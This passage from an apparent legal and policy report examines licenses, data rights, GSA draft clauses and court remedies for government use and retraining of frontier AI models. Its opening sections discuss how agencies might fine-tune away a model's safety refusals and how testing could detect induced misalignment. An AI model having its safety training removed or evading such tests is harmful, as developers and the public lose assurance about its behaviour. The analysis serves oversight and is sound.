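- general ability tests, so that nobody mistakes a weaker model for a misaligned one

There have to be plenty of prompts. If refusals of prohibited requests fell from 96% to 90%, a test with n such requests for each copy would measure that 6-point drop with a standard error of

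√[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.10) / n]

This is 3.6 points for 100 requests, so the drop could be chance, and 1.1 points for 1,000 requests, which would leave little doubt.

The agency could also check the dataset before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model read sample rows from a dataset, rate them for features that tend to cause broad misalignment, and flag rows for removal. The agency would spend little money on this, and it is probably worth doing. But the German experiment suggests that a row can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another, so checking individual rows can't replace testing the finished model.

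The agency and the company running its machines are best placed to do all this. The Pentagon and the cloud providers could test an altered copy the way they already test each new version of Claude, though whether they would is not public. Those tests would probably detect worse summaries, but they could miss that the model had stopped refusing something only Anthropic wanted it to refuse.

The developer would depend on somebody telling it that the model had been retrained. A contract could require the holder to report any retraining and to run the developer's tests before using the new copy, but it is unclear whether any Pentagon contract does. The known reporting duty is the companies' duty to report to the Pentagon. If the developer heard nothing, it would go on publishing an evaluation that didn't apply to the copy used by one of its most sensitive customers, and it might be blamed if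 that copy misbehaved.

### What a state could do and what is documented

A government that holds a frontier model's weights could retrain the model if it had the chips, the staff and a few thousand suitable examples. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos is on a machine that could probably retrain it. It is not public whether the laboratory has permission or the tools to alter the model.

In the documented plans, the developers do the training. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon wanted companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train models on classified data, including surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. A copy of the model would go to an accredited data center, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would need security clearances to see the data. The Pentagon planned to test the process on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department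 reportedly plans to train AI models on classified* attributes the report to MIT Technology Review and adds that the training would produce separate military versions of the models. In France, Mistral is to fine-tune its own models on defense data.

Under such a plan, the developer would at least know that the model had changed, and its engineers could test for side effects. But secrecy rules might keep the results from the people who write the developer's published evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps its data inside the department's environment and doesn't use it for training, so ordinary conversations should not change the weights.

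Neither the court findings on Claude Gov nor the reporting on OpenAI's contract describes an agency removing safety training from a proprietary model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an agency could do it on a classified network without telling the developer or anyone else. But it would be easier for an agency to ask the developer for a version that refuses less, because it then wouldn't have to retrain each new model itself.

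## License terms and data rights in delivered weights

An agency with the skill to retrain a model may still lack permission to do so. A government rarely owns the software it pays for, so the permission comes from a license.

### What the government gets for its money

The owner of software decides who may copy it, change it or pass it on. A license gives someone else permission to do some of these things, sometimes for a limited time or purpose. Data rights are the government's license rights in the software and technical data that a contractor delivers. The standard defense license is irrevocable, so the contractor can't withdraw it after a dispute, but the contractor keeps every right it doesn't grant.

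The Pentagon rewrote these rules during a government-wide overhaul of procurement regulations, and DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* has applied since February 1, 2026. Under a class deviation, contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, use a new text in place of the published regulation. According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, formal rulemaking will follow, so the clause numbers could change again. For now, clause 252.227-7989 covers software and technical data that are not commercial, and clause 252.227-7990 covers technical data about commercial products. Older contracts may still contain the previous clauses, such as 252.227-7013 for technical data and 252.227-7014 for software.

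The Pentagon has no standard clause for commercial software, which means software that people use for nongovernmental purposes and that a company has sold, licensed or offered to the public. The definition also covers software that would need only minor modification to meet the government's requirements. The Pentagon's policy is to accept the company's customary public license unless it conflicts with procurement law or doesn't meet users' needs. Officials can negotiate for more rights but may not demand them. The civilian rules have moved in a similar direction. As the law firm PilieroMazza points out, the overhaul deleted their standard commercial software license, clause 52.227-19.

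For other software, the government's license depends mainly on who paid for development.

| License | When it applies | Copying and modifying | Sharing with other contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial license | The software is commercial | As the license says | As the license says |
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all development | No limits | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | Public and private money paid for development | No limits inside the government | For government purposes only, under nondisclosure terms |
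| Restricted rights | Private money paid for all development | One computer at a time, plus backups; the same limits apply to modified versions | For a few tasks, such as fixing faults or responding to urgent tactical situations |

Government purpose rights normally turn into unlimited rights after five years, though the two sides can agree on a different period. The government could then let another company sell the software commercially.

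Restricted rights are poorly suited to AI models because they let no more than one terminal or central processing unit access the program, unless the contract provides otherwise. A frontier model runs on many chips and serves many people at once, so an agency with only these rights couldn't lawfully use it in the normal way and would have to negotiate for broader rights.

### Where a usage policy fits

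None of the three standard categories of rights limits what the government can use the software for. A "government purpose" is any activity in which the US government is a party, including transfers to foreign governments. Restricted rights limit the number of computers and copies, but an agency could use its one permitted computer for surveillance.

A usage policy therefore fits most easily into a commercial license, where the developer writes the terms. For noncommercial software, the two sides would have to negotiate a special license, and DoD tells contracting officers that they may not accept less than restricted rights. A license that banned mass surveillance might count as less, because the standard license contains no such ban. DoD could then argue that its own rules prevented it from agreeing to the developer's limits.

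So it matters whether a model like Claude Gov is commercial. Ordinary Claude probably is, even though the public uses it only as a service and never receives the weights, because the definition covers software the company has licensed to the public, whether or not it has handed over copies. Claude Gov is a harder case because only government customers can get it. It would qualify if Anthropic made only minor modifications to Claude to produce it. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny share of the computing used to train the original model, which supports calling it minor. But it can change which requests a model answers, and the Pentagon wanted Claude Gov partly for that reason. The definitions in the data-rights rules don't explain how to measure a modification.

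### Whether weights are software

The definitions also leave it unclear how to classify weights. A computer program is a set of instructions or rules that can make a computer perform an operation, but a file of weights does nothing without another program to run it. "Computer software" is a wider term that includes algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone reproduce or recreate the software. Weights fit this definition reasonably well, because nobody could recreate a model's behavior without them.

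But the same definition excludes databases. A database is a "collection of data recorded in a form capable of being processed by a computer", which is also a fair description of a file of weights. If weights are a database, they may count as technical data, meaning recorded information of a scientific or technical nature that isn't software. Someone could also argue that the weights of a general chat model aren't scientific or technical information, which would make them neither software nor technical data. The standard clauses would then give the government no rights in them, and its rights would depend only on the wording of the contract.

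For a commercial model developed entirely with private money, the classification could have these effects:

- **Software:** the developer's license decides whether the agency may copy or retrain the model, and for which purposes.
- **Technical data:** clause 252.227-7990 would let the government use, copy and modify the weights internally, whatever the developer's usual license says. The government would generally need the developer's written permission to give them to a third party, which might include a cloud company.
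- **Neither:** the agency has only the rights that the contract spells out.

Classifying weights as technical data carries another risk for developers, because the government gets much broader rights in technical data needed to install, operate or maintain a product, even if private money paid for all of it. This rule seems intended for material such as manuals and repair instructions. But a model can't operate without its weights, so an official could claim that they are operating data and that the government may share them freely. The developer could persuasively answer that the weights are the product, not information about how to run it, but it would rather not rely on that argument to protect its most valuable asset.

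Weights are probably best classified as software when a developer delivers them with the program that runs them, because neither is useful alone and the customer licenses them together. No court seems to have decided the question. The Pentagon's guidance on AI lists weights under "Model Data", which matches none of the legal categories. The simplest solution is a contract that mentions weights by name.

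### Other transaction agreements

Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are outside these rules because they are other transaction agreements, which are contracts for prototypes to which most ordinary procurement rules don't apply. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that such agreements don't have to contain any of the standard clauses. Anthropic described its July 2025 deal with the Pentagon as a two-year agreement of this type.

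If an ordinary contract for noncommercial software doesn't mention fine-tuning, the source of the funding still determines the license, and the license determines whether the agency may modify the software. An other transaction agreement has no such default license. If the agreement doesn't mention fine-tuning, the developer can argue that it never gave permission, and the agency can argue that fine-tuning is a normal way of using a model. A court would have only the agreement and the negotiations to go on.

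A developer that supplies a prime contractor has more to lose under an other transaction agreement than one that contracts directly with the Pentagon. Under the ordinary rules, subcontractors should receive the same protection for their software as prime contractors, and they can ask to deal directly with the Pentagon when it challenges a restriction. In an other transaction agreement, somebody has to write these protections in. The rights that the Pentagon or its contractors received in Claude Gov's weights don't seem to be public.

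Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* notes that the Defense Department's manual on technical data also covers other transaction agreements. The manual gives officials instructions on what to plan for, but a developer has only the duties it agrees to.

### The Pentagon's guidance on retraining

In August 2025, the Pentagon published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a 15-page supplement to its general guidebook on intellectual property. Trope quotes from it at length. Its list of possible goals for an AI program includes:

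- maintaining a system without depending on the contractor
- retraining or tuning models on new data
- having the government or outside partners modify the system
- transferring it to other government platforms or to allies

The guidance therefore aims for systems that can still improve if the original supplier leaves. Planners who expect to retrain a model should work out how to secure rights to its training data, weights and supporting documents. The guidance also lists protecting privately developed technology, so the Pentagon recognized that suppliers would have something to lose.

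The Pentagon learned to worry about data rights from aircraft and vehicles. A 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described programs that had bought equipment without the rights needed to maintain it. The Air Force, for example, wanted to service the C-17 transport plane at its own depots but lacked the technical data, which some suppliers declined to provide. The auditors advised securing such rights early, while the government has the most bargaining power. For software in general, the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* now advises programs to negotiate for source code, data sets and anything else needed to run the product, which for an AI model would include the weights.

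Trope counts nine references to retraining in the guidance and objects that the guidance doesn't specify who would do it. The developer, a competitor or the Pentagon could retrain the model, with very different consequences. Trope imagines a model built only for aerial reconnaissance that the Pentagon later retrains to pick targets for a drone. If the two sides had never discussed who controls retraining, the developer might discover that it had licensed a use it thought it had ruled out.

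This is a good reason to settle the matter in the contract. Trope goes further and infers that the Pentagon wants to retrain models mainly to change their behavior rather than to keep them working well. The evidence is a passage that describes weights as determining the ability to "maintain and retrain models" and to "modify the model's behavior". But that passage only describes what weights make possible, and it lists maintenance first. An agency also has an ordinary reason to retrain a model if its training data lacks the names of this year's equipment.

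The guidance also can't give the Pentagon rights that the regulations don't. The parent guidebook creates no new law, according to *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition*. Contracting officers may not require a company to give up more than the standard rights in privately funded software to win a contract. But when they compare bids, they may consider how a bidder's restrictions would affect the government. A developer that forbids retraining can still compete, but it may lose to one that allows it.

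Permission to retrain a model is separate from the any-lawful-use term that Hegseth ordered five months later. That term covers what an agency may use a model for, so it wouldn't by itself let the agency change the weights if the model declined a lawful task. A developer could also allow retraining but keep its bans on certain uses. The agency could then train away a refusal, but it would still breach its contract if it used the model for a banned task.

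### The March draft for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a single clause covering purposes, refusals and ownership. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. The clause was meant for GSA's schedule contracts, which are standing agreements that other agencies use to order products at set terms. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract.

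The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out that this included terms the government had already accepted. A prime contractor would also have been responsible for making its AI supplier comply, even if the supplier had signed nothing with the government. A developer's usage policy would therefore have lost most of its legal force. The developer's main protection would have been a provision letting the two sides agree to change the license terms for a particular order.

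The draft also barred an AI system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or its supplier. But it added that this should not be read as requiring "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights".

The developer would have to change a filter that blocks a lawful request because of the developer's policy, but apparently would not have to change a model that declines the request because of its safety training. It is odd to prohibit a refusal but excuse the supplier from changing the model when that is the only reliable way to remove it. The most sensible reading is that the agency wanted to stop companies from imposing limits on a customer after delivery, and was willing to accept the models they had already built.

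The clause would have given developers a strange incentive to train any limit they wanted to keep into the model, because the same limit in a contract or a filter would have been defeated. But a trained refusal is less precise than a contract term, because it responds only to the prompt.

Under the March draft, the government would own its data and all "custom developments", including changes made to a model by training or fine-tuning it for the government under the contract. The contractor or its supplier would keep the underlying system and the base model, but could use the custom developments only to perform the contract, unless the contracting officer allowed another use. If an engineer fine-tuning a government model found a way to stop it from misreading harmless requests, the company might need permission to use that work in its public model.

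Under other provisions, a developer's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government would see a log of each access. The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret. If a contractor's change to a service weakened its safety guardrails, the contractor would have to report the change within seven days of identifying it.

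Despite its breadth, the draft didn't entitle an agency to a copy of the weights. The license covered operating the system "through agreed-upon methods", which could mean sending prompts to the developer's servers. It also didn't mention a right to modify the base model.

### The June revision

After industry objected, GSA published a new draft on June 17. The license is still irrevocable while the work lasts, but it now covers only the "specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. It is also limited to commercially available features unless the parties specify otherwise.

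Suppose an agency orders a model for summarizing procurement documents. Under the March draft, the agency could have used the same model to search purchased phone records if that was lawful. Under the June draft, it would need a new order or a broader one. This change protects the developer when an agency finds new uses over time, but less when the agency knows what it wants from the start, because it can ask for a broad scope in the first order. The developer would at least see the wording before agreeing to it.

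The revised GSA clause probably no longer bans refusals. The March draft included that ban in the government's right to enter data and receive answers. According to Venable, the new license gives the government the right to operate the model, let staff and contractors use it, and connect it to government systems. Neither Venable's comparison of the drafts nor Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions a ban on refusals in the revision.

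Under the new draft, a contractor doesn't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring describes this as an exception to the contractor's duty to document how its system works. An agency therefore can't demand the weights as proof of compliance, though a developer could still agree to deliver a copy.

The revision also protects "Background Data", material the contractor already owned and feeds into the model, such as a reference library. But the government would still own custom developments, according to PubKGroup, a procurement news service. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) adds that any rights a contractor acquires in government data or related improvements would pass to the government as soon as they arise.

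The June draft divides suppliers into four roles, which are developing a model, hosting it, adapting it for a particular use and delivering the finished product. Each role would carry its own duties, passed down through the prime contractor. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable. A contractor can download an open model without dealing with its developer, so there may be nobody to sign the terms. PSC also asked the agency to narrow the government's ownership rights.

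As of early December 2026, the clause still seems to be a proposal. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments by August 3 and said it would then decide on further action, such as a deviation or formal rulemaking. Until GSA issues a final version, the clause binds nobody, although an agency can negotiate similar terms in an individual contract.

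A final clause could also affect the Pentagon, because the Pentagon's own data-rights rules don't apply to software it buys through GSA schedule contracts. The same model could therefore come with different rights depending on which office ordered it and how.

### A private model fine-tuned with public money

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion of its own money on a base model. The Pentagon then pays it a fixed price of $5 million to fine-tune the model on government intelligence reports and deliver the result. Write θ for the base weights and Δ for the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. The delivered weights are

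θ_new = θ + Δ

The developer owns θ, which it finished before the contract began. The government owns its reports, but under the defense rules this doesn't make it the owner of a model trained on them, because the license depends on who paid, not on whose data the developer used. The developer therefore owns Δ too, unless the contract transfers it. Only the government's license remains to be settled.

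If the fine-tuning was only a minor modification, the whole model is commercial software. The developer's license then covers θ_new, and the Pentagon gets no additional rights for the $5 million it spent improving the model. The Pentagon may retrain θ_new or give it to another company only if the license allows it.

If the modification was more than minor, the government's rights depend on who paid for it. Under the rules, agencies must assess funding for the smallest practical part of the software that they can separate from the rest. Public money paid for Δ, so the government would have unlimited rights in Δ, while the developer's usual license would still cover θ. Even if the developer spent $3 million more than the fixed price to finish the job, Δ would count as entirely publicly funded, because such overruns don't count under the rules.

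The worst case for the developer is a finding that nobody can practically separate θ from Δ. The model would then have mixed funding, and the government would get government purpose rights in all of it. The rules set no minimum public share of the funding, so about 0.5% could be enough. The Pentagon could retrain the model or hire a competitor to do so, and after five years it could let that competitor sell the model.

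The developer still has the original weights, θ, so it can subtract them from the delivered weights, θ_new, and show exactly what change, Δ, the government paid for. But after ordinary fine-tuning, almost every number in the delivered file combines the developer's original value with a publicly funded change, and the Pentagon can't use its rights in Δ without also using θ.

Engineers can avoid the problem by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the base model. For a table of weights W, a common type of adapter calculates

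W_new = W + BA

where B and A are two much narrower tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of width 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The developer can store them in a separate file and leave W untouched. The publicly funded part is then easy to identify, although it still does nothing without the base model.

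Under the GSA drafts, the government would own the custom development, while the developer would still own the base model. If the two are in one file, each party would own part of it. The government's license to use the base model would end with the contract, so the government could own a fine-tuned model that it no longer had permission to run. The developer would also have to delete its copy of the custom work when the contract ends.

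The table shows the results if the contract contains no special terms. "Separable" and "inseparable" refer to the changes that the government paid for.

| Purchase | Owner of the changes | May the agency retrain the model? | May another contractor retrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract, commercial software | Developer | Only if the license allows it | Only if the license allows it |
| Defense contract, separable changes | Developer, with unlimited rights for the government | The changes, yes; the base model only if its license allows it | The same |
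| Defense contract, inseparable changes | Developer, with government purpose rights for the government | Yes | Yes, for government purposes |
| Other transaction agreement | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |
| GSA's March or June draft | Government | The changes, yes; neither draft is known to grant a right to alter the base model | The same |

An agency that fine-tunes a model itself needs the right to modify it. Restricted rights include this, as long as the agency keeps the modified version within the same limits on computers and copies. A commercial license might not include it, and an agency that fine-tuned the model anyway would be breaking the license even if it used only its own money, staff and data. The developer would then have to rely on legal remedies.

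### Words that would change the result

A few phrases in the contract could settle most of this:

- **"Computer software, including model weights"** would prevent the argument that weights are a database or operating data.
- **"Modify, including by fine-tuning"** would let the agency retrain the model. Adding "on behalf of the government by its contractors" would let it hire someone else to do the work.
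- **"The adapter is a separate deliverable"**, with its own price, would keep the publicly funded part apart from the base model.
- **"Custom developments exclude the base model and any copy of its weights"** would keep the government's ownership under the GSA drafts from spreading to the whole file.
- **"The usage policy applies to modified versions"** would stop an agency from arguing that the developer's bans ended when it retrained the model.

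The ordinary defense rules for noncommercial software also require the developer to list, before the award, the restrictions it claims and to mark what it delivers with the correct legend. If it omits the legend, officials may presume that they can release the software without restriction, and the developer generally has six months to ask for a correction. A file of weights has no title page, so the legend would have to go in an accompanying file or in the metadata stored with the weights, and someone copying the model might leave it out.

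A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers should also check whether its contract contains clause 252.227-7995, which lets the government order software that the contractor created during the work. The government can do this until three years after it accepts everything else or ends the contract, whichever is later. The clause shouldn't cover the base model, which existed before the work began. But the fine-tuned version was created during the work, so if its weights count as software, an agency that had only used the model over a network could ask for a copy.

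## Legal remedies when an agency exceeds its license

A private company that breaks a software license can face damages and a court order to stop. The US government has more protection because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue it without its consent. Congress must give this consent unequivocally in a statute, as the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large money claims against the government, restated in *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (2026). A developer that thinks an agency has misused its model therefore needs a statute that covers its complaint, and that statute determines which court it goes to and what it can win.

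### Why an order to stop is hard to get

The Tucker Act covers claims for money under a contract, a regulation, a statute or the Constitution. These claims go to the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears only cases against the government. The Act excludes cases "sounding in tort", which are those based on civil wrongs such as negligence (quoted in Dorsey & Whitney, 2025).

To get an order stopping the agency, a developer would normally sue in district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows suits against agencies for relief other than money. But that law doesn't apply if another statute implicitly forbids the relief. The government argues that the Tucker Act does this for contract disputes (Jacobson and Lewis, *Overcoming the Tucker Act After Department of Education v. California*, 2025). In April 2025, the Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument by 5–4 in an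 emergency order on education grants. In August, it suggested that challenges to terminated health grants also belong in the Court of Federal Claims (Columbia Law School, *Court of Federal Claims*, 2025).

Both orders were provisional. Still, a developer asking a district judge to make the Pentagon follow a usage policy would probably lose, because its claim would be more clearly contractual than a grant dispute is. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion in district court because that case concerned the Constitution and the limits of the department's powers, not a breached license.

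The claims court can issue orders only in addition to a money judgment, and Jacobson and Lewis note that it rarely does. PubK describes a construction company that lost a contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs and asked the court to stop the department from hiring a replacement. The court refused, partly because it had not yet entered any judgment.

### Claims for breach of contract

The Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure for disputes under most procurement contracts. The contractor must send a written claim to the contracting officer within six years and certify any claim over $100,000. For claims over that amount, the officer has 60 days to issue a decision or name a later date for one. A contractor that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the claims court within 12 months.

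To win damages, the developer has to prove that it had a contract with the government, that the contract prohibited what the agency did, and that the breach caused a loss. It can recover the loss with interest. The board or the court can also interpret the contract without awarding money, which may be the most useful result for a developer that cares about its limits on use. If a judge ruled that a ban on "mass surveillance" covered searches of purchased phone records, the agency's lawyers would probably advise it to stop. But the agency could also renegotiate the contract or buy from someone else.

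Remedies under other transaction agreements are less certain. These agreements aren't procurement contracts, so the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to them automatically. The developer could rely on the Tucker Act, which covers "any express or implied contract with the United States", and sue in the claims court without first going to a contracting officer. But courts have rarely ruled on breaches of these agreements, and judges have disagreed about whether they can hear related suits by companies that lost a competition for one. The agreement may also set its own dispute procedure, which often ends with a decision by a senior official, so a developer that wants a judge to decide should have the agreement say so.

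### Copyright and patent claims

A developer can also claim that the agency infringed its copyright or patent. The U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* (section 1498) sends such claims to the claims court and provides for "reasonable and entire compensation", but not for an order to stop the infringement. The same limits apply when a contractor infringes while working for the government with its authorization or consent, so the developer generally has to sue the United States instead of the contractor. In May 2026, for example, the Federal Circuit left in place a ruling that a NASA subcontractor was immune from patent claims over its work on a helicopter sent to Mars, according to Mealey's *Full Federal Circuit Rejects Bid To Reconsider Martian Helicopter Patent* (2026).

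For a patent claim, the developer needs a patent on a technique that the agency used without permission, such as a way of running or fine-tuning large models. For a copyright claim, it has to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the agency copied or altered the work outside its license. Neither claim requires a contract with the government. A copyright owner can't recover for infringements that happened more than three years before it sued, but the time an agency spends considering a written claim doesn't count toward the three years.

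Breaking a license term is infringement if the term is a condition, and grounds for a contract claim if it is a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who fails to meet it is copying without a license. A covenant is only a promise, and courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties plainly intended a condition.

### The Navy's 429,567 copies

The distinction decided *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2021), a case about graphics software from a small German company. The program, BS Contact Geo, displays terrain and buildings in three dimensions, and the Navy used it to view its bases. Through a reseller, the Navy bought one license in 2006 for $990, 100 in 2008 for $30,000 and 18 in 2012 for $5,490. Licenses of this type allow one installation on one computer.

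Bitmanagement normally required users to contact it for a key that unlocked the program on a particular computer. This wasn't possible on the Navy's secure network, so the company supplied keys that worked on any machine. In 2011, the Navy proposed using 20 unused licenses in a different way. It would install the program widely and use a tracking program, Flexera, to limit how many people could run it at once. The Navy also expected to learn from the tracking how many more licenses it should buy. Bitmanagement agreed by email, but the two sides never signed a contract that set out this arrangement.

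The Navy began installing the program across its network in July 2013 and eventually made 429,567 copies. Flexera never tracked the part of the program that ran in web browsers. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. After a trial in 2019, the claims court ruled for the Navy because the emails and the company's conduct amounted to an implied license to make the copies.

In February 2021 the Federal Circuit accepted that the Navy had an implied license to copy Bitmanagement's software, but held that the license required the Navy to track the software's use with Flexera. The judges could see no reason for a company to let a customer make unlimited free copies of a commercial product without tracking. The Navy had not met this condition, so its copying infringed the copyright. The government argued that Bitmanagement had failed to supply a version that Flexera could track. The court answered that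 only the Navy could check whether the tracking worked, and that if the condition was impossible to meet, the Navy could not lawfully have made the copies.

Bitmanagement wanted $200 for every copy, or $85,913,400. The claims court instead worked out what the two sides would have agreed to in 2013 if they had negotiated a license for what the Navy went on to do. It found that the Navy would have bought 597 licenses for individual users and another 100 for simultaneous use:

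597 × $200 + 100 × $350 = $154,400

This comes to about 36 cents per copy. The court issued its damages opinion in November 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bitmanagement Loses Bid to Boost Software Copyright Recovery* (2025), and Bitmanagement appealed. The Federal Circuit upheld the award on January 7, 2025, in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), because damages depend on the owner's loss, not the government's benefit. Bitmanagement was in poor financial condition and sold only a few licenses a year, so the Navy would have had the stronger position in a negotiation.

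Bitmanagement might have won more with better evidence. The trial judge was attracted to its argument that the Navy benefited from having the program ready on every computer, but the company never put a price on that convenience. *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga* (Wilson, 2025) advises software companies to negotiate terms carefully and make sure they can enforce them. Bitmanagement's terms were reasonable, but it relied on the Navy to apply them.

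### A customer that counted its own copies

Such self-monitoring failed badly in a more recent case. In 2013, the government licensed 4DD's program TETRA to connect military and veterans' health records. The license covered 64 processor cores and 50 users, and allowed only one backup copy. TETRA had built-in methods for detecting unauthorized copies, but they posed a security risk on the government's networks. According to the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), the government was therefore responsible for monitoring itself.

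A government contractor made thousands of extra copies of 4DD's software. In August 2014, 4DD asked to be paid for an estimated 68 additional cores, and the two sides settled the following March on 168 cores for about $1.7 million. During the negotiations, an official ordered the deletion of every copy at a government test center. After 4DD sued, the Court of Federal Claims found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores and 171,421 user licenses. In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA*, the court wrote that officials "tried to hide the infringement by destroying evidence". It made findings against the government because of the missing evidence and ordered it to pay about $1.1 million in sanctions.

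4DD sought more than $5 billion and won about $12.7 million. In July 2026, the Federal Circuit vacated that award and sent the case back. The trial judge had assumed that the negotiators would have known the government would later abandon the program, which nobody could have foreseen. Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026) reports that 4DD has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the price should come from licenses the two sides had actually negotiated.

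### What a forbidden use would cost the government

Bitmanagement and 4DD both complained that the government had made too many copies. An agency that uses one licensed copy of a model for surveillance may not make any more. If this counts as infringement at all, the damages would be roughly

damages = price of a license that allows the use − price already paid

Suppose a developer charges $20 million a year for a model and bans its use for mass surveillance. A rival charges the same for a comparable model that the government may use for any lawful purpose. The government would argue that the equal prices show that removing the ban adds no market value.

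The developer does hardly better if the court prices the extra use by volume. If an office sends 40,000 prompts, and each prompt and its answer total 5,000 tokens, the office uses 200 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that is $2,000, and an agency with an unlimited plan would already have paid for it. The developer could instead ask for minimum statutory damages of $750 for each work infringed.

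A developer could reply that it would never have sold permission at that price. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business instead of dropping its bans, which is good evidence that it valued them highly. The court could take this into account because it has to consider each side's past licensing practices and goals, but it would also consider what alternatives the government had. In the 4DD case, the Federal Circuit allowed the trial judge to treat a cheaper program as weakening 4DD's bargaining position, even though that program did only some of the same work. Anthropic would therefore have had a better argument in January 2026, when it says Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, than after eight other companies signed agreements in May.

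The developer also can't win extra damages when an agency breaks the ban deliberately, so the agency can in effect infringe first and buy its license afterwards. The trial judge in the 4DD case had awarded $150,000 for one group of copies, the amount available against a private company for willful infringement. The Federal Circuit called this a legal error, because section 1498 comes from the government's power to take private property for public use and pay for it.

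A contract claim has the same weakness, since the developer still has to prove a financial loss. It might try to show that customers left when they learned about the surveillance, but it would have to prove that the breach caused them to leave. The two sides could agree on damages in advance, but the sum would have to be a reasonable forecast of the loss, and a developer that put a price on forbidden surveillance might seem to be offering it for sale.

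Unauthorized fine-tuning or copying to more machines would be easier to value. Developers charge for custom models and larger deployments, so a court would have prices to compare.

### Disclosed trade secrets

A developer could lose far more if an agency gave its weights to a competitor. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. That case concerned pesticide data a company had submitted to a regulator. The developer would have to show in the claims court that the weights were secret, that the government had given it good reason to expect confidentiality, and that an authorized official disclosed or used them in a way that destroyed their value, which probably rules out claims over theft by a foreign spy.

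If the developer succeeded, it could recover the market value of what it lost, which could be very large for a frontier model. The government would probably argue that the license determines who may receive the weights, so the developer has a contract claim, not a constitutional one.

This claim doesn't help when an agency keeps the weights secret but uses them for a forbidden purpose. A developer also can't get around section 1498 by turning an infringement claim into a takings claim. The Federal Circuit rejected this for patents in *Golden v. US* (2026), and Mealey's *Federal Circuit* (2026) reports a similar June ruling for copyright.

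A developer that learns of a planned disclosure in time might be able to stop it. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let a company ask a district court to keep the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data, because the company's claim rested on secrecy law, not only on a contract. It is uncertain how well this approach would survive the Supreme Court's recent orders.

### Developers without a government contract

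A developer that supplies a prime contractor usually can't bring its own claim under the Contract Disputes Act. It can ask the contractor to bring one on its behalf, but the contractor may not want to accuse an important customer. The contractor also generally has to be liable to the developer for the loss, so it may have no claim to bring if their agreement frees it from responsibility for what the government does with the model.

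The developer might argue that its license is a separate contract with the government. Avue, a software company, made this argument after the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dismissed its claim. The Federal Circuit revived the case in March 2024, but decided only that Avue had alleged enough for the board to consider whether a contract existed (*CAFC Releases Decision Addressing CBCA's Jurisdiction over Software Developers*, 2024).

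The rules for challenging government purchases are also unhelpful to suppliers. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai* describes an AI company that objected to a purchase by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Federal Circuit held that only actual or prospective bidders can bring such a challenge, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

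Bitmanagement had no contract with the Navy either, and won because a copyright claim doesn't need one. A developer could try to bring the same kind of claim by making its license conditional on obeying the usage policy. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played a video game automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a condition is infringement only if the condition relates to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on surveillance is further from those rights than a rule about counting copies, so the developer would have to argue that the agency makes a new copy whenever it loads the model into a computer's memory. Even if the claims court accepted this, it might still value those copies at nothing, as the trial judge in the 4DD case did with copies in memory.

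If the contractor agreed to keep the government from using the model for surveillance but failed to, the developer can also sue the contractor for breach of contract in an ordinary court. However, the claims court can't hear a claim if the same plaintiff already has a suit over the same facts against someone who was acting for the government. Akin Gump's *Warp Speed to Two Forums* reports a ruling that this bar applies only when the other suit comes first, so a developer that wants to sue both the contractor and the government should file in the claims court first.

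### When the breach is classified

A developer may know only that an office used its model for something the license prohibits. The prompts that would prove it are on a classified network. The developer's lawyers would need clearances to read them, and the government could refuse to produce them under the state secrets privilege, which lets the head of a department withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The court would then decide whether the case can continue without it.

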